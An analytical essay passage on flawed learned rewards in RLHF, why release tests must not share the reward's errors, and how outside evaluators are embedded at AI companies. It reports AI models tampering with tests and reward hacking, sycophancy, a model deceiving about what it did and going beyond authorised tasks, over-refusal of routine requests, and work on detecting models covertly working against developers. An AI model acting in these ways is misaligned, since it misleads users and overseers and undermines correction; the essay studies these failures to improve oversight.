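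An exact check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, removes much of this uncertainty, because a persuasive argument for a wrong answer earns no reward. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, misled people far less often after training on correctness. A model can still invent its working or alter the test files, but developers can protect the files and add further checks.

Exact checks can also give a model too little to learn from. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training set of 5,584 problems, the starting model failed all eight attempts at 823 of them. A checker gives every such attempt a zero, so the model gets no signal about which came closest. Developers can use a learned judge to give partial credit, but this brings back some of the errors that the checker was meant to avoid.

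### What each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Non-stationary | Gameable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, divergence limits and quantilisers | Limit the damage | Keep more variety in answers | Limit change in the policy only | Limit how common exploits become |
| Ensembles and cautious scores | No help if all members omit the same thing | Help if they also model disagreement among people | Can lower scores for unfamiliar answers | Help with errors the members don't share |
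| Finding and relabelling errors | Helps if labellers can see what is missing | Little help | Helps if repeated | Helps with errors that labellers recognise |
| Calibrated judges | No help | Can report an even split | Need new labels as conditions change | Uncertain; no hacking in one short test |
| Rubrics | Add criteria that someone has thought of | Make trade-offs explicit | Easy to revise | Judge can still be fooled |
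| Exact checks | Cover only what they check | Help where there is one right answer | Need updating if the right answer changes | Strong if the model can't tamper with them |

Combining remedies would help, since they have different weaknesses. A company could use a rubric, have an ensemble apply it, limit divergence and relabel doubtful answers. But several of the remedies in the table depend on someone recognising a mistake or knowing what to look for, and adding more of the same kind doesn't supply that knowledge.

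### How far does the objection succeed?

The gap is not fixed. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a simple penalty turned a collapse into a small improvement. For maths problems with known answers, the reward can match the developers' goal closely, leaving little gap, at least if that goal is a correct final answer.

In each of these experiments, however, the researchers could check the learned reward against a better measure, such as a larger reward model or an answer key. They used that measure to choose the strength of a penalty or to find out whether the remedy had worked. A developer who has only the learned reward would see a stronger penalty lower the policy's score, whether the penalty had prevented harm or only held back useful improvement.

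It can also be hard to find a good stand-in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a remedy could look like a success by one judge's ratings and a failure by the other's.

The engineer might reply that a company with a better measure should train on it, which is good advice when the measure is cheap, as with an answer key. But suppose the health company pays someone to look up every study an answer cites, at ten minutes per answer. Checking one answer to each of 31,000 training prompts, the number used for InstructGPT, would take more than 5,000 hours, and training usually needs several answers per prompt. Checking 500 answers from the finished model would take about 83 hours. The company can therefore afford to check the finished model this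 way but not to use the check as a reward, and it needs such a check to know whether any of these remedies stopped the assistant from inventing studies.

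## Why must the release test not share the training reward's errors?

The health company could test its finished assistant by asking raters to compare new answers with old ones, again for two minutes each. The new answers would almost certainly win, because training selected them to win such comparisons. If the assistant had learned to invent clinical studies, these raters would miss the inventions for the same reason the original raters did.

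### Where the errors fall

Suppose the assistant starts with 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. The reward gives low scores to 90 of them, and training removes those. Now compare two release tests, each of which would have caught 90 of the original 100. The first misses the same 10 behaviours as the reward, so it catches none of those that remain. The second makes mistakes that are independent of the reward's, so it catches about 9 of the remaining 10.

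The company could not tell these tests apart by trying them on the starting model, because both catch 90% there. After training, one of them catches nothing and so gives a perfect result. That result is worthless as evidence because the assistant would pass whether 10 harmful behaviours remained or none.

An independent test can be more useful than one that shares the reward's errors, even if it is much less accurate. An independent test that would have caught only 60 of the original 100 behaviours finds about 6 of the remaining 10. A test that would have caught 95, including all 90 that the reward catches, finds 5 of the remaining 10.

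Most real tests overlap partly with the reward. If the reward and the test each miss a share m of the behaviours, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{test misses} \mid \text{reward missed}) = m + \varphi\,(1-m)$$

If m is 0.1 and φ is 0.5, the test misses 55% of what the reward missed, so it catches 4.5 of the 10. If φ were about 0.56, the correlation between the errors of Afrin and Shihab's AI judges, the test would catch only about 4.

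Unlike in this example, real training doesn't remove everything the reward penalises, and it can make some of the bad behaviours that the reward fails to penalise more common. If the reward overrates answers that cite invented studies, the assistant will cite more of them than it did at the start, and a test with the same weakness will show an improvement. Such a test can reveal that training failed to produce the behaviour the reward favours, but not that the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

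Full independence is rare, because some failures are hard for anyone to notice. A rater, a reward model and an AI judge can all miss an invented study if none of them can search medical journals. Giving a judge access to the journals would help much more than replacing it with another judge that also lacks access. The company also has to count false alarms, because a test that flagged every answer would catch all 10 behaviours but be useless.

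### Why a good reward model is not enough

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) described an early version of this problem as *objective mismatch*. The term comes from a kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor overall may not lead to the best actions. Similarly, in RLHF, success at one of the three stages (fitting the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result) does not guarantee success at the next.

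Lambert and Calandra blamed the mismatch partly on treating a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, and partly on evaluations that cover only some of a model's uses. One of their examples is the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They also noted that reward models often reached only 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

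They hoped to bring the three stages closer together, for instance by calibrating training against the final evaluations. This could produce a better model, but it makes those evaluations less useful for deciding on release. Training calibrated against an evaluation also picks up its errors, so the company would need a separate test to find them.

Lambert and Calandra ran no experiments of their own. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

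More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The gold reward clearly fell for some pairs and hardly fell for others with similar accuracy. By the study's ranking measure, choosing the most accurate proxy for reinforcement learning was about as good as always getting the second-best policy.

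With reinforcement learning, accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.53 with the policy's results on those prompts, but for maths the correlation was only 0.15. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning best when the test compared answers near the top of the gold ranking with answers in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards highly ranked answers, so agreement on those answers matters most.

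These correlations may make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in random label errors. If all ten overrated the same feature, the gold reward would overrate it too, and the experiment would not count it as a mistake. A real reward can share a mistake with its raters, and neither its accuracy nor this kind of experiment would reveal it. Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO, accuracy had almost no relation to quality even without shared mistakes.

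### What the release test should look for

Each of the four properties of learned rewards suggests something to test, because each describes where the reward is likely to be wrong.

| Property | What the test should add | For the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Outcomes that raters could not see | Look up every cited study, and run a trial to find out whether readers with urgent symptoms seek help |
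| Inconsistent | Results for each group as well as the average | Check separately how well the answers serve people with the condition that only the fuller answer mentions |
| Non-stationary | Fresh questions, current facts and long conversations | Ask about the painkiller after the guidelines change, and follow someone who wants to drink less over many messages |
| Gameable | Changes to form that keep the substance, and changes to substance that keep the form | Remove headings and confident phrases, then replace a real study with an invented one |

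An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose a condition affects 2% of users, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 5% of their questions. That is only one harmful answer in 1,000 overall. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the company needs to check 59 answers to people with the condition. A random sample would have to contain about 2,950 answers to include that many, so the company can check far fewer answers if it seeks out those cases.

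Fresh questions should also differ in kind from the old ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning methods with strong benchmark scores struggled when researchers changed the type of problem, its difficulty or the assumptions behind it. A thousand new questions about headaches would give the health company little evidence of how the assistant handles blood test results.

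Developers already test many things that a preference reward may miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and safety in tasks where the model acts as an agent. The number of tests matters less than whether they can be wrong in the same way. If a single AI judge marked ten tests and favoured longer answers, all ten results would share that bias.

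### Changing the form or the substance

An evaluator stress test checks whether gains in a judge's scores come from better content or depend on features such as format. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) do this by making controlled changes to a model's output and checking that the changes preserve its meaning.

Suppose the health company's new assistant beats the old one in 62% of comparisons. The company then rewrites both sets of answers in the same plain style, without headings or confident flourishes, and the new assistant wins only 53%. Most of its apparent advantage came from style. An ordinary test set, however large, could not have shown this, because style and content would have improved together in every example.

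Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 human-labelled cases, using two judges and models of two sizes. Its precision was 74.2%, so about a quarter of its alarms were false. Its recall was 78.6%, so it missed about a fifth of the gaming. According to the abstract, warning signs appeared before quality declined, and acting on them raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers by 8.3 percentage points.

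Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common gaming is. If half the labelled cases involved gaming, the method raised false alarms on about 27% of the honest ones. At that false-alarm rate, only about 13% of alarms would be correct if 5% of answers involved gaming. The company could therefore use the method to choose which answers to examine closely, but it shouldn't treat an alarm as proof of gaming.

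The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for simpler reinforcement learning tasks. The same figures appear in an earlier version by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which describes six detectors. Two of them compare the proxy reward with the true reward. That is possible in a video game with a known objective, but a developer of a health assistant has no true reward to compare against, so the results for language models are more relevant here.

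An automatic grader should also give an answer a lower score when the answer is made worse. *RubricRobustness* tests this by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text in answers the grader has already scored. If the score barely changes, it does not reflect the substance of the answer.

The health company could use the same idea to estimate what its release test misses. It could replace a real study with an invented one in 50 answers and count how many of the invented studies the test catches. If the test catches only 4, its failure to find invented studies in the assistant's own answers is weak evidence that there are none. A higher count would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the company's invented studies may be easier to spot than those that survived training.

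Adding another test does not always reveal much more. In the study by Gabor and colleagues, agents tried to pass visible tests, and hidden unit tests did not add much because an AI judge that read the code already provided a different kind of evidence.

### From single answers to whole conversations

Release tests often give a model one prompt and check its reply. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that such tests, and the refusal rates developers calculate from them, may not show how a model behaves in real use. In one of its examples, according to Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem harmless, even though the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

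Anthropic recommends using one AI model to play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. If the tested model gives an inappropriate reply at any point, it fails the whole conversation. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, the failure rate is 2% in a single-prompt test but about 33% in a test that uses 20-reply conversations. Real replies are not independent, and a user who gradually changes the context may make an inappropriate reply more likely each time.

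Counting refusals can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about self-harm may score very well on safety, although someone with suicidal thoughts may need a kind reply and help finding support. If the training reward also favours refusal, the release test will not detect the error. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

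The paper warns that AI judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, and may mark a response containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. Learned rewards can overvalue length and reassuring phrases too. An AI judge that scores whole conversations may therefore still share some of the reward's errors, so the company would need people to check a sample of its decisions.

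### How many requirements are enough?

Even a varied set of tests covers only some of what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes Aligned-PAC, a framework for studying whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard approach in learning theory.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this problem with the example of a cow detector. If all its training pictures show cows in grassy fields, it may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. New pictures of cows in fields would not reveal the mistake, but a picture of a cow on sand would. Developers therefore need to hold back whole requirements as well as examples.

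In the framework, a requirement consists of a way to measure loss, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. The health company might require that when people describe a possible stroke, at most 10% of answers fail to recommend urgent care. It might also have separate requirements for citations and drug interactions. Each requirement has its own limit, so excellent citations can't make up for a failure on strokes. The framework treats these requirements as random draws from a larger population, and is used to estimate what share of that population the model violates.

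Developers can check whether a model has learned more than the training requirements by comparing its violations of those requirements with its violations of new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the difference the *mis-alignment gap*. Estimating it to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 14,000 new requirements with their simplest method, which uses squared violations.

It takes far fewer to certify that serious violations are rare. The developer draws n requirements that the model was not trained on, tests k fresh examples of each, and accepts the model only if it meets the limit on every requirement. Let γ be a margin above the limit and ε the largest acceptable share of requirements that the model violates by more than γ. If the true share is larger than ε, then

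$$P(\text{model passes all } n) \;\le\; \exp\!\big(-n\,\varepsilon\,(1-e^{-2k\gamma^2})\big)$$

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to choose

$$k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

With a margin of 0.1, a violation rate of 5% and a failure chance of 5%, k is 35 and n is 120, so the company needs 4,200 examples in all. Testing 35 examples gives at least an even chance of catching a requirement that the assistant violates by more than 0.1. If more than 5% of requirements have such violations, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance of getting through 120 draws without a failure is below 5%.

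A model has to be well inside the limits to pass reliably. In the stroke example, the limit is 3 bad answers out of 35. If every requirement had the same limit and the assistant gave bad answers 5% of the time on each, it would pass any single requirement about 90% of the time but would almost never pass all 120. If it gave bad answers 1% of the time, it would pass all of them about 95% of the time.

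The margin is too loose for serious harms. With a limit of 10% and a margin of 0.1, a requirement counts as violated under the certificate only if more than 20% of answers are bad. Under the general formula, reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 3,466 examples per requirement. The company needs far fewer if it tolerates no bad answers in the sample, because an assistant that gives bad answers more than 1% of the time has at least an even chance of giving one in 69 examples. The company could then test 120 requirements with 69 examples each, or 8,280 in total.

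The certificate covers only the population of requirements the company draws from. If nobody thought to require real citations, none of the 120 drawn requirements will test for them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but note that it might share blind spots with the model it tests. Near-duplicates are another danger, because 120 versions of the same requirement would test little beyond that requirement.

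The theorem also takes the measured loss as given. If the judge accepts invented studies, the assistant can violate a citation requirement in every answer and still pass the test. More draws would not help, because the judge would accept the invented studies each time. The company therefore has to check separately that its requirements cover what matters and that its judges correctly measure whether answers meet them.

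Even with perfect judges, the guarantee allows serious violations of up to 5% of requirements, possibly including the most important ones. A model that passes can also have less than a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose 90% of the models a company tests are unacceptable and 5% of those pass, while 95% of the acceptable ones pass. About a third of the models that pass would then be unacceptable. The guarantee applies to a model that the developer finalised before the test, so using the results to improve the model or choose between versions calls for a new test.

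### Two release decisions

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

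Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the evaluations and the users' response.

Users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. People who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up during training and prefer it again in a comparison test, so the test does little to check the training feedback. The expert testers offered a different kind of evidence, but only an impression, and OpenAI had no measurement to set against the favourable numbers. A test of whether the model agreed with false or harmful statements could have provided one. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with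 a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking with users.

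According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it within its authority. A score for completed tasks could have hidden this trade-off, because a model can finish more tasks either by working harder or by taking steps that nobody approved. Separate tests of scope and honest reporting made the gains from unapproved steps visible.

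The two cases fit the argument about shared errors but don't prove it. OpenAI had other reasons for caution in 2026, including security incidents involving its experimental models and growing outside scrutiny. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the press accounts give neither Astra's scores nor the standard it failed to meet. No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model.

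A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest reward hacking rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That is a good result, but it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the faults that held back GPT-6.1. To find out, outsiders would need to see how the later model performs on tests of authorisation and honest reporting.

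## What makes an evaluation independent, and who provides it?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, so an internal test can stop a release. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what those tests measured and how close the decision was. People who call for an independent evaluation may mean that the test's errors should differ from the reward's, that the training team shouldn't be able to prepare the model for the test, or that the people who run it should gain nothing if the model passes.

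### Errors, information and interests

An evaluation has *independent errors* when its data, judges and methods differ enough from those behind the reward that it doesn't miss the same things. The health company could achieve this without outsiders by having two of its own doctors look up every study the assistant cites. The doctors might still want the launch to go ahead because their bonuses depend on it. If they also send the training team every question the assistant failed, the team can train on those questions before the next test.

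*Independent information* means that the training team neither sees the test nor tunes the model to it. The company could withhold 1,000 new questions from the training team and ask its usual raters to compare the answers, spending two minutes on each comparison. The team couldn't have prepared for those questions, but the raters would still approve answers that cite invented studies, and they would still work for the company.

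An evaluator has *independent interests* if it doesn't gain when an assistant passes. A charity with no ties to the company could pay for a test and publish whatever it found. But if it used questions the company had already trained on and an AI judge that favours confident citations, it could report in good faith that a dangerous assistant was safe.

Real evaluations also have some of these kinds of independence without the others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each used its own methods but was judging a competitor, so it could gain from a harsh verdict, or be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore all the useful test designs, which is a reason to have several evaluators even if all are honest.

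When the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it was an outside reviewer, but part of its evidence came from Anthropic's internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. If Anthropic's staff held the same mistaken belief, it could therefore have passed into the review. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence so that readers could see where this might have happened.

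### What each kind prevents, and what it costs

A test can find what the reward missed when its errors are independent of the reward's. To make them independent, an evaluator has to know how the developer built the reward. An outsider who doesn't know that the health company's raters had two minutes and no access to journals may well hire raters with the same limits. The evaluator therefore needs to learn a great deal about training without revealing much about the test to the training team.

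Withholding the test from the training team prevents the team from fitting the model to it, whether on purpose or by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. But developers can't easily fix a failure they can't examine. If the evaluator hands over the 20 questions the assistant got wrong, the company can look for the cause, but the evaluator then needs new questions for the next test. Keeping the test secret also prevents other researchers from checking its quality.

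An evaluator whose interests are independent of the result has less reason to choose whichever reasonable method gives a particular answer. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the evaluator could defend using any of five tests whose results are independent. An evaluator who wants a pass can run all five and report a favourable one without falsifying anything. The chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A fee that depends on the result could create this temptation, and so could the hope of more work from the company.

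Outsiders usually have less access than employees and know less about the model. An employee can test an unreleased model without its safeguards, look through the training data and ask the person who collected it what went wrong. An outsider with an ordinary account can do none of this. The company can offer more access, but it then has more secrets to protect and more reason to control who gets access and what they publish.

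### The September pledges

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but remain employees of another organisation, an arrangement meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

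On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what they thought such arrangements needed in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
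- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to redactions that are limited in time and purpose.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
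- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Most of these conditions concern interests and access. Using several organisations with different expertise, as the signatories propose, would also help with shared errors. The five conditions do not include keeping evaluators' tests away from the people who train the models, although the signatories say their list is not comprehensive. Some signatories work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, so they have a professional stake in the terms. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, also signed.

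OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors a few days later. They include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But for a fault such as invented studies, a delay past the launch would keep the finding from users when they most need it.

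### What Anthropic has put in place

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

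Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest level and is free to publish unfavourable findings. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so an evaluator can reach a substantial size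 without charging the companies it examines.

Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture less clearly meets that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluators and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Readers have less reason to trust a favourable report from an evaluator that needs the developer's business, though payment doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI could also help it find faults that a research organisation would miss.

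### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each assessor has a different task:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; some researchers |
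| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
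| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | Internal models and systems, with few details published |

Transluce comes closest to checking for shared errors, because its task is to examine the tests themselves. If the judge in OpenAI's deception evaluation shared a weakness with the training reward, someone reading the transcripts might notice that the judge had approved a false claim. Transluce can also use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models.

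Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the participating staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. The two organisations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, which may give Transluce some reason to avoid a dispute now.

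OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model awaiting release is usually still internal, so if Transluce found a serious fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, the public usually could not learn about it from Transluce's report before the launch. However, the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

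Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

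Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models better, but a finding that goes straight to the training team can't also serve as a test that the team hasn't seen.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

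OpenAI argues that access should depend on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI offering assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, such as source code, model checkpoints and discussions with staff. OpenAI also points out that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and expects to deepen the relationships over time.

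Critics reply that Altman promised more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She says that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on it.

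Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. In response to the announcement, he accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from an overpromise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

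The critics are right about the promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has little reason to understate what it received.

OpenAI has a better case that narrow assessments can still be useful. METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading Slack, and it sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed. However, the company helps decide where evaluators look. Suppose the health company lets an evaluator test its assistant's answers on diabetes, but all the studies the assistant invents concern migraine. A chance remark from an employee might have led the evaluator to the right subject. Von Arx values open conversations with staff because employees can tell assessors what they have missed.

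Independent evaluators also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Outside evaluators who rely on AI to examine AI may reintroduce the shared errors they were supposed to avoid.

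### From access to evidence

Several companies have committed to giving evaluators access, but the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. An evaluator with a desk at the health company could read a memo stating that the assistant rarely invents studies. Checking whether the studies cited in 500 answers exist would provide evidence, because the result could contradict the memo. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

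Evaluators may also have good evidence that they can't show anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a high-access study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers move faster.

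METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, which is much better than a report with undisclosed omissions. But METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have chosen the same one. They have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence from Anthropic matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

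### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The best count so far comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper and three co-authors. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

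Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

An unannounced fix therefore counts as no response, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. They may have good reasons to say little about security weaknesses in particular. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from a problem the company has merely stopped discussing.

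Companies sometimes report how they responded to outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, with helping the company strengthen its safeguards and fix security problems. Because OpenAI chose to publicise these examples, they show that outside testing can lead to changes but don't show how often it does.

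The Belfer researchers also looked for effects on policy and found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

### Who can stop a release?

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI link their new arrangements to the accord, which is voluntary and has no legal force.

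Some of the outside work isn't designed to inform a particular release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies and intended to repeat the exercise periodically instead of timing it to launches. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Assessing models at these stages makes sense because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But a company could complete such an assessment without any outsider testing the next model it launches.

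State laws differ on whether AI developers must have outside audits. Illinois SB 315 requires them for some developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. A law that requires an audit doesn't necessarily require the developer to pass it before release. Unless the law also provides a power to block the launch, the developer can go ahead even if the auditor reports a serious fault.

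The EU's AI Act gives a stronger power to a regulator, the European Commission. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The experts cannot order any of these steps.

Anthropic's leaders compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can publish its concerns. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and board committee, but the terms it has published give it no power to delay a release.

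## Can the release evaluation itself become a gamed proxy?

Suppose two outside doctors look up every study that the health assistant cites in 500 answers, and the company releases the assistant only if very few of the studies are invented. The doctors don't share the raters' blind spot, but their test is a proxy too. It measures whether the citations in answers to 500 selected questions are real, while the company wants people to understand their situation and act sensibly. A sceptic could fairly ask why this proxy deserves more trust than the reward.

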